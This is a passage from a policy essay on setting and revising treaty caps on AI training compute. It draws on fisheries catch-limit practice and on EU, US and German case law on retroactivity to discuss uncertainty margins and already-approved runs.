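The overfishing limit is the catch that corresponds to the highest sustainable rate of fishing, given the estimated size of the stock. The acceptable biological catch allows for scientific uncertainty in that estimate. The annual catch limit can be lower still, to allow for late or false catch reports and other difficulties in controlling the catch. In the compute example, the overfishing limit corresponds to the central cap and the acceptable biological catch to the cautious one. Uncertainty about the number of FLOP in a run would be a reason to lower the cap further.

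Each council decides how much risk to accept. The guidelines suggest choosing a probability of at least 50 per cent that the acceptable catch will not cause overfishing. A council may therefore set the acceptable catch equal to the overfishing limit, leaving no margin, though NMFS expects most to set it lower. The guidelines list the "degree of retrospective revision" of past assessments among the sources of uncertainty. By statute, the guidelines are advisory and do not have the force of law, as NMFS acknowledged when it proposed an earlier version.

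The Gulf Council's *Inventory of ABC Control Rule Tier Systems* (2019) describes how the Mid-Atlantic council's scientific committee calculates catch levels. For some stocks, the committee adjusts the probability distribution of the overfishing limit, using default levels of uncertainty drawn partly from published research, then finds the catch that matches the chance of overfishing the council accepts. If the committee can't produce a distribution, it calculates the catch from 75 per cent of the fishing rate that would give the largest long-term yield.

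A compute authority could copy both steps by widening the interval from Ho and colleagues to reflect disagreement with other studies, and by setting a fallback for times when no estimate is good enough. The fallback would be harder to choose than in fisheries, because a 25 per cent reduction is small compared with the disagreements about training efficiency.

The guidelines also let a council phase in a change to a catch limit over up to three years, because sudden cuts can hurt the industry, provided that the catch never exceeds the current overfishing limit. This works only if there was a margin to begin with. A compute authority could similarly lower its cautious cap in steps, as long as it stayed below the revised central cap. But with a doubling time of 6.1 months, the central cap falls about 60-fold in three years, so the steps would have to be much quicker.

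### Estimates that keep moving the same way

A margin based on random error is too small if the estimates are biased. Fisheries scientists often find that each new year of data lowers their estimates of how large a fish stock was in earlier years. They call this a retrospective pattern. The term also covers the reverse, where each new assessment raises the earlier estimates.

Mohn's rho measures the size of the pattern. Scientists remove the last year of data, rerun the same model and note its estimate for what is now the final year. They compare this with the estimate for that year from the full data, then repeat the exercise with two years removed, three years removed and so on, usually up to five or seven. Rho is the average relative difference:

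```
rho = average of (shortened estimate − full estimate) / full estimate
adjusted estimate = latest estimate / (1 + rho)
```

If the shortened runs were 25 per cent too high on average, rho is 0.25, and scientists would adjust a new estimate of 100,000 tonnes to 80,000. In the north-eastern United States, they generally make this adjustment only when the pattern is strong, meaning that the adjusted figure lies outside the 90 per cent interval of the original.

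*Uncertainty in stock assessment estimates for New England groundfish* (Wiedenmann and Jensen, 2018) shows what happens when such errors persist. It compares targets with outcomes from 2004 to 2014 for 15 stocks of cod, haddock, flounder and similar fish. On average, fishermen caught 29 per cent less than the target, yet the share of the stock they removed each year was 151 per cent above target. They overfished while obeying the limits, mainly because the assessments had overestimated how many fish there were.

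Fewer young fish also often joined the stocks than in the past, which made the targets even more optimistic. Wiedenmann and Jensen could not explain the repeated overestimates, and they caution that later assessments may change the figures they treated as true. But the consequences were serious. Managers were rebuilding 14 stocks and had expected most of them to recover by 2014, but nine had not.

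Wiedenmann and Jensen describe an older Canadian case with a clearer cause. Assessments of northern cod assumed that the catch per day of fishing rose and fell with the stock. In fact, it rose as the stock shrank, so the model overestimated how many fish were left. The resulting catch limits were too high and contributed to the stock's collapse in the early 1990s.

Estimates of training efficiency could be biased for a similar reason. If developers keep their best techniques secret for a year or two, the published data will always understate recent progress, and the authority will repeatedly have to raise its first estimate of A. Suppose reruns on shortened data give values of A that average 20 per cent too low. Rho is then −0.2, and the authority should raise an estimate of A from 8 to 10. This lowers the cap in the original example from 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²⁴ FLOP, so the authority would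 not have approved the example run of 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

An authority could run this check before it had published any figures, since the check needs only one dataset and one model, while Mankiw and Shapiro's test needs years of official vintages. Ho and colleagues have released their data and code, so someone could refit their equation to the models published up to 2019, then up to 2020, and so on. But every rerun uses the current, corrected data and the current method, so rho can't account for later corrections like the one that cut the doubling time from 8.4 months to 6.1.

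Adjusting for rho isn't always enough in fisheries either, because it assumes that the bias will continue at its past average. According to Wiedenmann and Jensen, Stephen Ralston and others measured how much the estimates for each stock off the western United States had changed from one assessment to the next, including changes caused by new methods. Managers could use the results to choose a suitable buffer. This approach would suit a compute cap better than an interval from a single equation, but an authority would first need a history of revisions.

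### Herring in 2018 and cod in 2014

The Atlantic herring fishery is an example of what can happen without a buffer. NMFS's *Adjustment to 2018 Atlantic Herring Management Area Sub-Annual Catch Limits* (2018) explains that the acceptable catch for 2018 was 111,000 tonnes, equal to the overfishing limit. At the time, NMFS estimated that the chance of overfishing was at most 50 per cent, which met the guidelines. It then made small deductions for uncertainty about a Canadian fishery and divided the quota between four areas.

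In June 2018, halfway through the season, a new assessment found that the number of young herring had been at record lows for five years. If fishermen took the full 111,000 tonnes, the overfishing limit for 2019 would have to fall by nearly 90 per cent, to 13,700 tonnes. The New England Fishery Management Council recommended cutting the 2018 limits to 53,655 tonnes in total. According to further projections, that catch had a 69 per cent chance of causing overfishing, so the National Marine Fisheries Service went lower, to 49,900 tonnes. The cut took effect on 22 August, without the usual notice and comment period.

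NMFS thus cut by more than half the quotas it had already issued. A 25 per cent buffer would not have prevented this, because the original limit would still have been about 83,000 tonnes. NMFS attributed the decline to poor recruitment (too few young fish) and did not mention a retrospective pattern, so the herring case is evidence about buffers more than about rho.

Nearly all the public comments favoured the cut. Fishermen had caught only 49,500 tonnes in 2017 and were catching less in 2018, so NMFS did not expect them to reach even the reduced limits. In the area with the largest cut, they had landed about 1,200 tonnes by 20 July out of an allowance of 43,763. Most of the quota that NMFS withdrew was therefore unlikely to be used. A developer usually intends to use all of an approved run, and would probably object more to a cut.

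NMFS had again set the limit at the 50 per cent point, with no margin for the next revision. The limits for 2019 were much lower, and NMFS puts the area limits at 15,065 tonnes in total. After a new assessment in 2024, NMFS again cut the herring limits mid-season in 2025, according to NEFMC.

The Gulf of Maine cod fishery is a better guide to what happens when people want to use their quotas. In 2014 an updated assessment found the stock at a historic low. NMFS (2014) considered lowering the catch limit partway through the fishing year, which would have meant recalling quota from fishermen. It decided against this because a recall would be complex, slow and hard to do fairly so late in the year.

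Instead, NMFS left the limit in place and made the fish harder to catch. It closed large areas of sea, limited each trip to 200 pounds of cod, banned recreational fishermen from keeping any, and withdrew an exemption that had let some boats use extra nets. It estimated that the closures would have cut commercial catches by 68 to 82 per cent if they had lasted all year and fishermen had not changed their habits. Fishermen's quotas stayed the same size but lost much of their practical value.

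According to NMFS's *Gulf of Maine Haddock Annual Catch Limit Revision* (2014), the agency raised the haddock limit in the same waters that same week, after new scientific evidence about the stock. It apparently found it manageable to add quota partway through the year, but not to take it back. This favours starting with a low limit, because an authority can raise it later without taking anything from anyone.

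### The argument for a margin

The argument for a cautious cap on compute depends on three claims: that a cap set too high does more harm than one set too low, that nobody can undo that harm, and that the authority would discover its mistake too late to prevent the harm. If any of these is false, setting the cap at the central estimate and revising it later might work just as well.

Nobody knows how much training compute would produce a dangerous system, and Scher and colleagues recommend caution because they consider setting a threshold too high much worse than setting it too low. Their argument is about where danger begins, which corresponds to the ceiling in the cap formula, but it also applies to A, since underestimating A lets dangerous runs through too. But if the states have already set the ceiling ten times lower than they thought necessary, adding a tenfold margin on A would make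 the cap a hundred times lower overall, so they should decide on the total margin once.

The claim about permanence comes from Barnett (2026), who points out in *The Closing Window* that training leaves many copies of a model on different machines, and that the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte of storage. Even a developer that deleted every copy could not prove to a rival state that it had done so. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a handful, so governments would have to monitor far smaller installations than before the model was trained.

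The comparison with fisheries fails here, which strengthens the case for a margin. NMFS let some cod fishing continue in 2014 because it judged that the stock could still recover from that year's overfishing if stricter rules followed in 2015. If Barnett is right, there is no equivalent recovery from a dangerous model. However, this claim applies only to runs that produce a dangerous model. A run slightly above the ceiling might be harmless, particularly if the ceiling is cautious.

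Barnett also argues that nobody can recognise a point of no return in advance, because nobody knows what a model can do until it exists. He therefore advises governments to act early instead of waiting for clearer signs. He is writing about when to build a system of control, not which percentile to use, but setting a cap involves the same timing problem. At the chip speeds Scher and colleagues assume, 1,000 H100s would finish a run at the central cap of 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP in about eight days, while the revisions described earlier took months or years.

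The MIRI draft provides for monitoring during the run, which might reveal danger sooner than a revised estimate would. This weakens the claim that correction must come too late, but only if inspectors can recognise dangerous abilities in a partly trained model. Barnett also co-wrote the draft, so it and his paper are not independent support for caution.

### Lost benefits and the choice of percentile

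The most direct drawback of a margin is that it prevents useful work that developers could have done safely. If the central doubling time is right, a model trained at the fast-end cap uses only a tenth of the effective compute that the states meant to allow, which sets the developer back by about 20 months of algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up beneficial capabilities and impose costs on industry. They mainly argue that the alternative is worse, and they would let people keep using existing models.

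A very low cap would also face the enforcement problem that Koopmanschap and Barten describe. The MIRI draft would allow up to sixteen H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. By the draft's figures, such a cluster would need about 15 months to reach the central cap but only six or seven weeks to reach the fast-end cap. Past some point, a larger margin would therefore mainly restrain developers who obey the cap.

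Critics can also call the percentile arbitrary. Statisticians often report 90 or 95 per cent intervals by convention, and the choice between them changes the fast-end cap almost sevenfold. A cap at the fast end would also depend on doubling times that Ho and colleagues doubt.

Defenders can answer that the percentile should follow from how much worse one error is than the other. Suppose that setting the cap one doubling too high does k times as much harm as setting it one doubling too low, and that harm grows in proportion to the number of doublings. Let p be the chance that the cap is too high. Lowering it slightly then brings an expected gain of k × p and an expected loss of 1 − p, and the best cap is where the two are equal:

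```
k × p = 1 − p,   so   p = 1 / (1 + k)
```

If the two errors are equally bad, k is 1 and the cap should be set at the central figure. Accepting a 25 per cent chance that the cap is too high implies that a cap that is too high is three times as harmful as one that is too low, and accepting a 5 per cent chance implies that it is 19 times as harmful. States would still disagree about k, but they would be arguing about the harm each error would do rather than about a statistical convention. The formula doesn't justify using extreme percentiles, though, because raising k from 19 to 39 lowers the cap almost sevenfold, and nobody can judge harm that finely.

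### Whether the estimates are too uncertain for law

A more basic objection is that the range is too wide to justify a legal limit at any percentile. The two ends of the preferred interval give caps that differ by a factor of 35, and the caps from different studies differ by much more. A developer refused permission could reasonably argue that the evidence does not show whether its run exceeds the cap, and that the authority has presented a political choice as a measurement.

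American fisheries law provides a partial answer. The guidelines require managers to set a target for the long-term yield even if the data are too poor for a proper estimate, and to set it further below the theoretical maximum the less they know. Uncertainty therefore justifies a lower limit rather than no limit. But fisheries managers usually have regular surveys to check their estimates against, and their errors are smaller. The herring revision cut quotas by more than half, which would be a minor change for an estimate of training efficiency.

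Another reply is that a fixed cap also relies on an estimate. A treaty that never adjusts its cap effectively sets A at 1 for ever, which assumes that training methods have stopped improving. Hardly any of the published evidence supports that assumption. The objection seems right when applied to an authority that claims to have measured the cap to within a few per cent, but it is less convincing against states that openly choose a cautious schedule and explain which risks they have accepted.

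Defenders could also propose narrowing the range with smaller, supervised runs. The MIRI draft would already give inspectors the code and compute figures for the runs they approve, and an authority could use these to estimate A, though the draft does not propose this. The authority could train models with the methods of the base date and with current methods, at 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP, and measure how much compute the current methods save at each size. If the saving grew with size, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer, the authority would see the trend at scales far closer to the cap than the ones they tested.

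Better data would let the authority set a considerably higher cap with the same caution. If the authority halved the width of the interval for the doubling time on a logarithmic scale, the interval would run from about 4.5 to 8.3 months. The cap at the fast end would then be 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, almost four times as high as the present data allow. The central cap would be less than three times as high as the fast-end cap, instead of ten times.

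Supervised runs would still miss techniques that developers had not declared, and a developer who wanted a high cap would have reason to leave out its best ones. They would also show which methods save the most compute, which is research the MIRI draft is meant to restrict. The authority would therefore have to keep the detailed results secret, which would make it harder for outsiders to check the estimate behind the cap.

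## When applying a revised figure is retroactive

A margin makes it less likely that a revision will put an approved run over the cap, but it can't rule this out. A developer whose run ended up over the cap would probably complain that the authority was changing the rules after the fact. Whether the complaint is justified depends on what the authority does with the new figure. Courts in Europe and the United States have ruled on similar complaints about import charges, hospital payments, taxes and wind-farm permits. None of these cases concerned AI, so applying them to training runs requires inference.

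### Legal certainty, retroactive effect and legitimate expectations

Legal certainty is the principle that people must be able to know the rules that apply to them and plan accordingly. The Court of Justice of the European Union said in *Vysočina Wind a.s. v Česká republika* (2022) that this principle requires rules to be clear, precise and predictable, especially when they may harm someone.

A rule is retroactive if it changes the legal consequences of something that was already complete when the rule took effect. A legitimate expectation is a belief about one's legal position that courts will protect because the person had good reason to rely on it. An official approval is a much better reason for reliance than a hope that the law will stay the same.

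Legal certainty is a standard for rules in general, while a legitimate expectation belongs to a particular person. A backdated charge is retroactive even if the authorities warned traders about it, but traders who were warned may have no legitimate expectation of avoiding it. A company that loses an unused permit may have had good reason to rely on it, even though the loss affects only what the company can do in future.

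Suppose again that in month 30 the authority raises A for month 24 from 8 to 9, which lowers the cap for that month from 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP to 1.11 × 10²⁴. If it then fines the developer for the example run, it penalises a completed act that was lawful at the time. If it instead forbids the developer to train the model any further, it changes only the future consequences of that act, even though it does so because of the earlier run.

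Many constitutions, including the American one, forbid retroactive criminal punishment outright. Courts have more room in disputes about money, permits and civil claims.

### Backdated charges on wine and solar panels

The Court of Justice's *Racke v Hauptzollamt Mainz* (1979) is the case most favourable to a revisable cap. In early 1973, exchange rates were moving quickly, and the European Community, the EU's forerunner, used border charges and payments to offset the effect on farm prices. A regulation of 1 March extended the charges to certain imported wines, with effect from 26 February. The official journal issue containing it was dated 9 March but did not come out until 12 March. Racke, a German firm, had begun taking Yugoslav wine out of its customs warehouse on 9 March, and objected to the charges.

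The Court agreed that a measure must not apply to people before they have had a chance to learn of it, and that legal certainty generally rules out backdating. But it allowed an exception when the measure's purpose demands backdating and the authorities duly respect legitimate expectations. Racke lost because the charges had to follow exchange rates to work, so traders had to expect new amounts and new categories of goods. The European Commission had also taken special steps to inform the industries concerned, and the regulation reached back only two weeks. The Court also accepted a second regulation, published on 19 March, that changed the amounts again from 5 March.

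A compute cap would also rely on an official number that everyone expects to change, but the revisions described earlier took months or years, and a developer might have no warning of them. A treaty authority could cite *Racke* to defend a correction made within days of publication, but it could hardly do so for one made after six months.

The *Vysočina* case was about who should pay to dispose of old solar panels. Czech law charged the owners of solar plants, and one of them, Vysočina Wind, paid about €59,500 in 2015 and 2016. But a 2012 EU directive put the cost on producers for all panels sold to businesses after 13 August 2005. The company sued the Czech state for failing to implement the directive correctly. The Court had to decide whether the directive could validly apply to panels that producers had sold before it took effect on 13 August 2012.

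The Court of Justice of the European Union held the directive invalid for panels sold before it took effect. A new rule normally applies at once to the future effects of a situation that arose under an old one, and disposal could have seemed such an effect because the panels would not become waste for years. But earlier EU law had let states choose who paid, so producers could legitimately rely on those rules when they set their prices, and they could not change the prices afterwards. The directive was also meant to encourage designs that are easier to repair and recycle, which it could not do for panels already on the market.

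EU law had stated since 2002 that solar panels might be added to its waste rules. The Court held that this told producers they might have a duty for panels sold from some future date, but not for panels already sold. A treaty that said only that the authority may revise A would probably have the same weakness. Developers would know that future caps could change, but not that a revision could apply to runs they had finished.

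The Court contrasted the panels with its 2020 decision about a landfill on the edge of Rome. The University of Copenhagen's *EU-Domstolens dom af 14. maj 2020, 2. afd., sag C-15/19* (2020) reports the Court's ruling that waste producers must pay for looking after the site once it closes, whenever they deposited the waste. Italian law had previously required only ten years of this aftercare, according to an adviser's opinion for the Court of Justice of the European Union. The new rule lengthened that period while the landfill was still operating, so the Court treated the change as a future effect.

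In both cases, the rule imposed future costs for objects that already existed. The cases differed in whether the situation was still ongoing when the rule changed. It may also have mattered that a landfill still taking waste can raise its prices, while a producer can't reprice panels it has already sold.

### A recalculated wage index

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988) concerned a number much like A. Medicare, the public health insurance programme, limited the costs hospitals could claim, and the limits depended partly on an index of local hospital wages. In 1981 the health secretary removed federal hospitals' wages from the index. A court struck down the change because the secretary had not given notice or invited public comment, and the hospitals received payments under the old method.

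In 1984, after inviting comments, the secretary reissued the new method to cover a 15-month period that had begun in July 1981. Seven hospitals had to return more than $2 million. They sued, and the Supreme Court unanimously held that the reissued rule was invalid because an agency may make retroactive rules only if Congress has expressly given it that power.

The secretary had relied on a law that allowed "suitable retroactive corrective adjustments" to hospital payments. The Court held that this covered errors in an individual hospital's account, but not a change of method for every hospital. A compute authority could face the same limit. If an audit showed that the developer in the example had used 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP rather than the 1.2 × 10²⁴ it declared, the authority would be correcting one developer's account under a cap that everyone already knew. Raising A from 8 to 9, however, would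 change the calculation for every developer. If the law allowed only corrections to individual accounts, the authority could not apply the revised A to old runs.

Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but based it on the general statute for federal agencies, which defines a rule as a statement of "future effect". He distinguished "altering the past legal consequences of past actions" from what some lawyers call secondary retroactivity. As an example of the latter, the government may tax the future income of a trust set up when such income was tax-free. The tax makes the decision to set up the trust less attractive, but it doesn't change what the law was at the time.

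Secondary retroactivity can still be unlawful if it is unreasonable. Scalia's example is a rule that makes a large investment worthless after people made it in reliance on the old rule. He also rejected the argument that an agency may backdate a rule to fix its earlier mistake, which is roughly how an authority would defend applying a corrected A to old runs. But no other justice joined Scalia's opinion, and American appeals courts have since applied the limits on retroactive rules inconsistently, partly because they define retroactivity differently.

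The U.S. Supreme Court's *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994) applied a similar presumption to laws that Congress itself passes. A trial court had found that a co-worker sexually harassed the plaintiff, but not severely enough to justify her resignation, so she received nothing under the law of the time. While her appeal was pending, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 created a right to damages and a jury trial in such cases. The Court held that the act did not apply to claims that arose before it took effect.

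Under the *Landgraf* test, quoted in a later deportation ruling on the Medical and Public Health Law Site, a new law is retroactive if it "attaches new legal consequences to events completed before its enactment". A law is not retroactive merely because it upsets expectations or because the case arose from earlier conduct. *Retroactivity of Legislation (Update)* explains that a retroactive law can still apply to past events if the legislature's intention is clear.

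American courts are therefore more likely than EU courts to uphold a clause that is explicitly retroactive. The solar-panel directive expressly covered panels sold as far back as 2005, but the EU court refused to apply it to those sold before 2012. If a compute treaty expressly applied revised figures to finished runs, an American court might uphold the clause while a European one struck it down, and developers in different countries would face different rules under the same treaty.

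### True and quasi retroactivity in German law

German constitutional law distinguishes "true" from "quasi" retroactivity, which English writers sometimes call "apparent" retroactivity. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 17 December 2013* (2013) explains that a law has true retroactive effect if it changes a matter that is already settled. Such laws are generally unconstitutional when they impose a burden. Quasi-retroactive laws affect a matter that began earlier but is not yet settled, and are generally allowed.

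Whether a change is truly retroactive or only quasi-retroactive depends on when the matter it affects counts as settled. In Germany, for example, the duty to pay a year's income tax arises at the end of that year. If parliament passes a tax increase in October that applies to the whole year, the increase is formally quasi-retroactive, although people have already earned most of the income. If parliament passes the same increase for that year the following January, it is truly retroactive.

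The case was about banks that had lost money on shares in investment funds. Before December 2003, it was unclear whether they could deduct these losses from their taxable profits. Parliament then ruled out the deduction for every tax assessment still open, including those for 2001 and 2002, and the government called this an "editorial clarification". The court held by five votes to three that the new law was void for those two years. The old law could reasonably be read either way, so parliament had made new law for the past by choosing one reading.

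A compute authority could adapt the government's argument and say that the cap formula had not changed and the revision only revealed what the cap had been all along. The German reasoning counts against this if the treaty defines the cap by the published figure, because publishing a different figure then creates a different cap. The comparison is imperfect because the German dispute was about the meaning of a statute, not a measurement. The German court also left ordinary courts free to decide that the old tax law had always ruled out the deduction.

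Justice Johannes Masing dissented, arguing that the banks had no legitimate expectation to protect because nobody could have been confident about the old law. The authority could similarly argue that no developer should rely on such an uncertain estimate. But the majority held that ordinary uncertainty about a law does not remove the protection against retroactive change. A developer could also reply that it had relied on the published cap, which was exact, not on the accuracy of the estimate behind it.

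The court recognises several exceptions to the ban on true retroactivity. The most relevant here cover changes that people should have expected, changes that do little or no damage, and changes that an overriding public interest requires. The public-interest exception would be the authority's strongest argument if it had evidence that a model was dangerous. An 8 per cent excess over a cautious ceiling would be much weaker evidence of such an interest.

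### Five stages of a training run

In the example, whether applying the new figure is retroactive depends on how far the run has got in month 30. The table assumes that the treaty holds each run to the cap for the month of its approval, using the revised A.

| Stage in month 30 | Changes only the future | Changes the past |
|---|---|---|
| Approved but not begun | Forbidding the start | Penalising the developer's preparations |
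| Under way | Stopping or shortening the rest of the run | Penalising the training already done |
| Finished but not released | Restricting release | Treating the finished run as a breach |
| Released | Restricting further service | Penalising the training or the release |
| Due for further training | Forbidding or limiting more training | Penalising the original run |

If the developer has not started training, the new cap does not affect any completed training. In *British Beef Company Limited v Intervention Board For Agricultural Produce*, a 1978 case about the same kind of border charge as in *Racke*, the EU court held that traders normally owed the amount in force when they imported the goods, not when they signed the contract. By analogy, the cap in force when training starts would apply. But the developer has the authority's own approval for the run, not just a private contract.

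A German dispute over offshore wind farms is a closer match. Offshore Energy's *German Constitutional Court rules on complaints against Offshore Wind Energy Act* reports that a new planning system ended pending approval procedures and invalidated permits already issued. The court treated this as quasi-retroactive. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints against the Offshore Wind Energy Act partially successful* (2020) explains that the law was unconstitutional only insofar as it gave developers no compensation for planning and site investigation under the old rules. Cancelling an unused approval can therefore infringe a legitimate expectation even when the change applies only to the future.

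If the example run is instead halfway through, at 6 × 10²³ FLOP, stopping it would affect only the training still to come. The authority could also let the developer continue to 1.11 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 93 per cent of the planned run. The authority would have to count the FLOP already used, but that alone would not make the limit retroactive under *Landgraf*, because a new rule can take past events into account. German law would probably treat a run in progress much like an unfinished tax year, provided that the whole run counts as a single matter. If each day of training counted separately, the days already past would be settled.

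Once a training run is finished, a fine based on the revised figure would attach new legal consequences to a completed event, which is retroactive under *Landgraf* and true retroactivity in German law. Restricting the model's release would normally affect only future conduct, because the release has not yet happened and permission to train a model does not necessarily include permission to release it.

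The finished but unreleased model is still the hardest case to classify. A ban on release could destroy nearly all the value of the run, which Scalia might have considered unreasonable secondary retroactivity. The developer could also compare itself to the solar panel makers, because it can't recover the money it spent on training. But they had already sold their panels, while the developer still has the model and can decide what to do with it. In that respect the model is more like the landfill that was still operating.

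After release, whether applying a revised figure is retroactive depends on how the developer distributes the model. If users reach it through the developer's servers, each day of service is a new act that the authority could restrict. If the developer has published the model's parameters for anyone to download, the release is complete and nobody can fully reverse it. A new duty to pay for tracking every copy would resemble the disposal costs in *Vysočina*, since the developer could no longer change the terms on which it published the model.

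Further training is a new act, but the original run may determine how much of it the authority allows. Suppose the developer wants to add 4 × 10²² FLOP, and the treaty applies the cap for month 24 to the total. The total would be 1.24 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just within the original cap but above the revised one. Forbidding the extra training would be secondary retroactivity, like taxing the future income of a trust set up before the tax. If the treaty applied the cap for month 30 instead, the ordinary fall in the cap would rule out the extra training even without a revision.

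### What an approval certifies

The authority's reason for reopening a run also depends on what the original approval meant. If it certified that the run was within the cap as published on that day, then it was correct for the example run in month 24 and will remain correct however A is revised. The authority could still decide to restrict the model, but it would be changing its policy towards a lawful run, not correcting a mistaken approval.

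An approval could instead certify that the run's effective compute was below the ceiling. When A rises from 8 to 9, the example run's estimate moves above the ceiling, so the approval now appears to have been wrong. But the new A may reflect another laboratory's secret technique, so the authority would need evidence about this developer's own methods before calling the approval wrong.

If the approval certifies that the run is safe, a revision is even less conclusive. Compute is only a proxy for danger, so a figure 8 per cent over the ceiling might justify re-examining the model but would not show that it is unsafe. A dangerous ability found in testing would make the approval wrong even if A had never changed.

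| The approval certifies that | If A for month 24 rises from 8 to 9 | If tests find a dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|
| The run was within the published cap | Still correct | Still correct |
| Its effective compute was below the ceiling | Wrong, if the new A fits the developer's methods | Still correct |
| The run was safe | In doubt | Wrong |

The MIRI draft seems to combine these meanings, since its inspectors check the training code as well as the FLOP estimate. A developer might reasonably take such an approval as assurance that experts had checked more than the arithmetic, while the authority might mean only that it had found no reason to object. The authority would prevent this misunderstanding by stating in the approval what the approval means.

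Even if the approval was wrong, the authority should not penalise a developer that honestly declared its methods and stayed within the published cap, because the developer could not have known in month 24 that A would later become 9. On any of these readings, it could reasonably expect not to be punished for the run. But the German court protects reliance only when it is objectively justified, and a developer that concealed an efficient technique knew that the authority's estimate was too low for its own run. If the application rules required it to disclose the technique, the authority could also penalise the concealment without a retroactive rule, because the concealment was already a breach in month 24.

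### The state's treaty duty and the developer's licence

A treaty binds states, while a developer usually trains models under a licence from its own government. Under Article 28 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty does not bind a state in relation to acts that took place, or situations that ceased to exist, before the treaty entered into force for that state, unless the parties intend otherwise. The United States has not ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law.

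Suppose a government approves the example run under national law in month 24, and the compute treaty enters into force in month 26. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would finish the run before the treaty applied, so Article 28 would normally keep the run outside the treaty. On a cluster of 100, the run would still be under way, and the state would have to apply the treaty to the rest of it. The article also refers to situations that have ceased to exist, which suggests that a treaty could regulate a finished model that the developer still holds.

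Article 28 is little help with later revisions, though. If the treaty was already in force when the authority approved the run, a new value of A is a change under an existing treaty and doesn't bring a new one into force. Whether the value applies to old runs then depends mainly on the treaty's wording. If the states had to amend the treaty to allow such changes, the amendment would itself be a treaty, and Article 28 would apply to it.

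The new value of A can change a state's duties without changing the developer's licence. Suppose the treaty required states to halt any run above the revised cap, and the example run was under way in the United States. From the day the revision took effect, the United States would owe the other parties a duty to stop the run. The developer's licence would normally remain valid until an American agency suspended or withdrew it under American law. If the agency had no power to do so, the developer could keep training legally under American law while the United States was in breach of the treaty.

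Article 27 of the convention would bar the government from using its own licensing law to excuse the breach. Its agency might not be able to solve the problem with a backdated rule either, because under *Bowen* it would need express authority from Congress.

Treaty rules can bind companies directly if the states and their constitutions allow it. EU regulations work this way, so the charges in *Racke* applied to the importer without a separate German law. Directives generally need national legislation, and Vysočina Wind had to pay under Czech law even though it argued that the directive put the cost on someone else. Under a compute treaty without direct legal effect, developers would be in much the same position as Vysočina Wind. Their licences would determine what they could do, and the revised figure would affect them only once their own government had the legal power to apply it.

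## What to do with runs already approved

An authority that can lawfully apply a revised figure to an approved run still has to decide whether it should. Suppose it finds that training efficiency has been doubling every 6 months, not every 8. A for month 24 rises from 8 to 16, and the cap for that month falls from 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP to 6.25 × 10²³. The example run, at 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is now 1.92 times the cap. If the authority instead finds that efficiency has been doubling only every 12 months, A falls from 8 to 4 and the cap rises to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The example run is then well under the cap, but the authority may have refused other developers' runs that the revised cap would have allowed.

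If a run is over the revised cap, the authority could let it stand, permanently or until a set date. It could pause the run and review it, cancel it and compensate the developer, or deduct the excess from the developer's later runs. It could also leave the training alone and limit only further training or the model's release. The MIRI draft does not specify which option applies to runs that inspectors have approved, but it has a rule for models that predate the agreement. American regulators of nuclear plants and air pollution have had to make similar choices.

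### Grandfathering, with or without an end date

Under full grandfathering, the figure of 8 applies to the example run permanently. The developer can finish training, release the model and keep it in service, whatever the authority later learns about month 24. This is fair to a developer that declared its methods and kept to the published cap, since the mistake was the authority's. It also encourages developers to apply. If revisions could stop approved runs, honest developers would bear a risk that those training in secret avoided.

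A trained model doesn't wear out, unlike an old power plant and most other things that regulators exempt from new rules. Because the ceiling stays fixed, a model at 1.92 times the ceiling will still be at 1.92 times in ten years, and people may have made many copies of it by then.

Full grandfathering also protects a run no matter how badly its effective compute was underestimated. If the authority adopted Scher's forecast of 20-fold progress a year, A for month 24 would be 400, and the example run would be 48 times the cap. A treaty could protect only runs that turn out to be less than, say, twice the revised cap. This threshold would be arbitrary, but it would limit the harm from a very large revision.

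An expiry date is a compromise, and the treaty has to specify what the developer must do by that date. A deadline for starting the run seems necessary even if the authority never revises A. Suppose the 8-month doubling time is correct, but the developer waits until month 48 to begin the example run and uses that month's methods. A is then 64, so the run's effective compute is 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost eight times the ceiling. If approvals never expired, developers would have good reason to get them early and delay their runs.

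A deadline for finishing the run is harder to justify because it favours developers with more chips. If the authority gave every developer 30 days after a revision, a developer with 1,000 H100s could finish the example run from scratch. A developer with 100 would need about 140 days for the whole run, so it could finish in time only if 30 days or less of the run remained.

The authority could also set a date for withdrawing the finished model from service, which would give the developer time to earn back some of its costs and customers time to switch. But the date has no connection with how dangerous the model is. Six more months of service is too long if the model is dangerous, and there is little reason to withdraw a harmless model at all. An expiry date also can't work for a model that anyone can download.

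### Air permits and tightened standards

American air-pollution law shows how a grandfathering promise can fail in court. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on pollutants in outdoor air and must review them every five years. Anyone building a large power plant needs a permit, and to get one they must show that the plant will not cause pollution to exceed those limits.

In the Ninth Circuit's *Sierra Club v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2014), the standards tightened while a company waited for its permit. Avenal Power applied in February 2008 to build a 600-megawatt gas-fired plant in California. The law gave the EPA a year to decide on a complete application, but the agency missed the deadline. New hourly limits on nitrogen dioxide and sulphur dioxide took effect in 2010, and controls on greenhouse gases followed in January 2011. When Avenal sued for a permit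 under the old standards, the EPA first argued that the law forbade it to issue one. It then changed its position and issued the permit in May 2011.

Environmental groups challenged the permit, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck it down. The court held that the Clean Air Act requires a plant to meet the standards in force when the EPA issues the permit. The EPA could not waive them for one applicant, even one it had treated badly.

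The court distinguished this waiver from the EPA's usual practice of writing an exemption into each new standard. A 2013 rule on fine particles, for instance, exempted applications that were complete by 14 December 2012. The court did not decide whether such exemptions were lawful.

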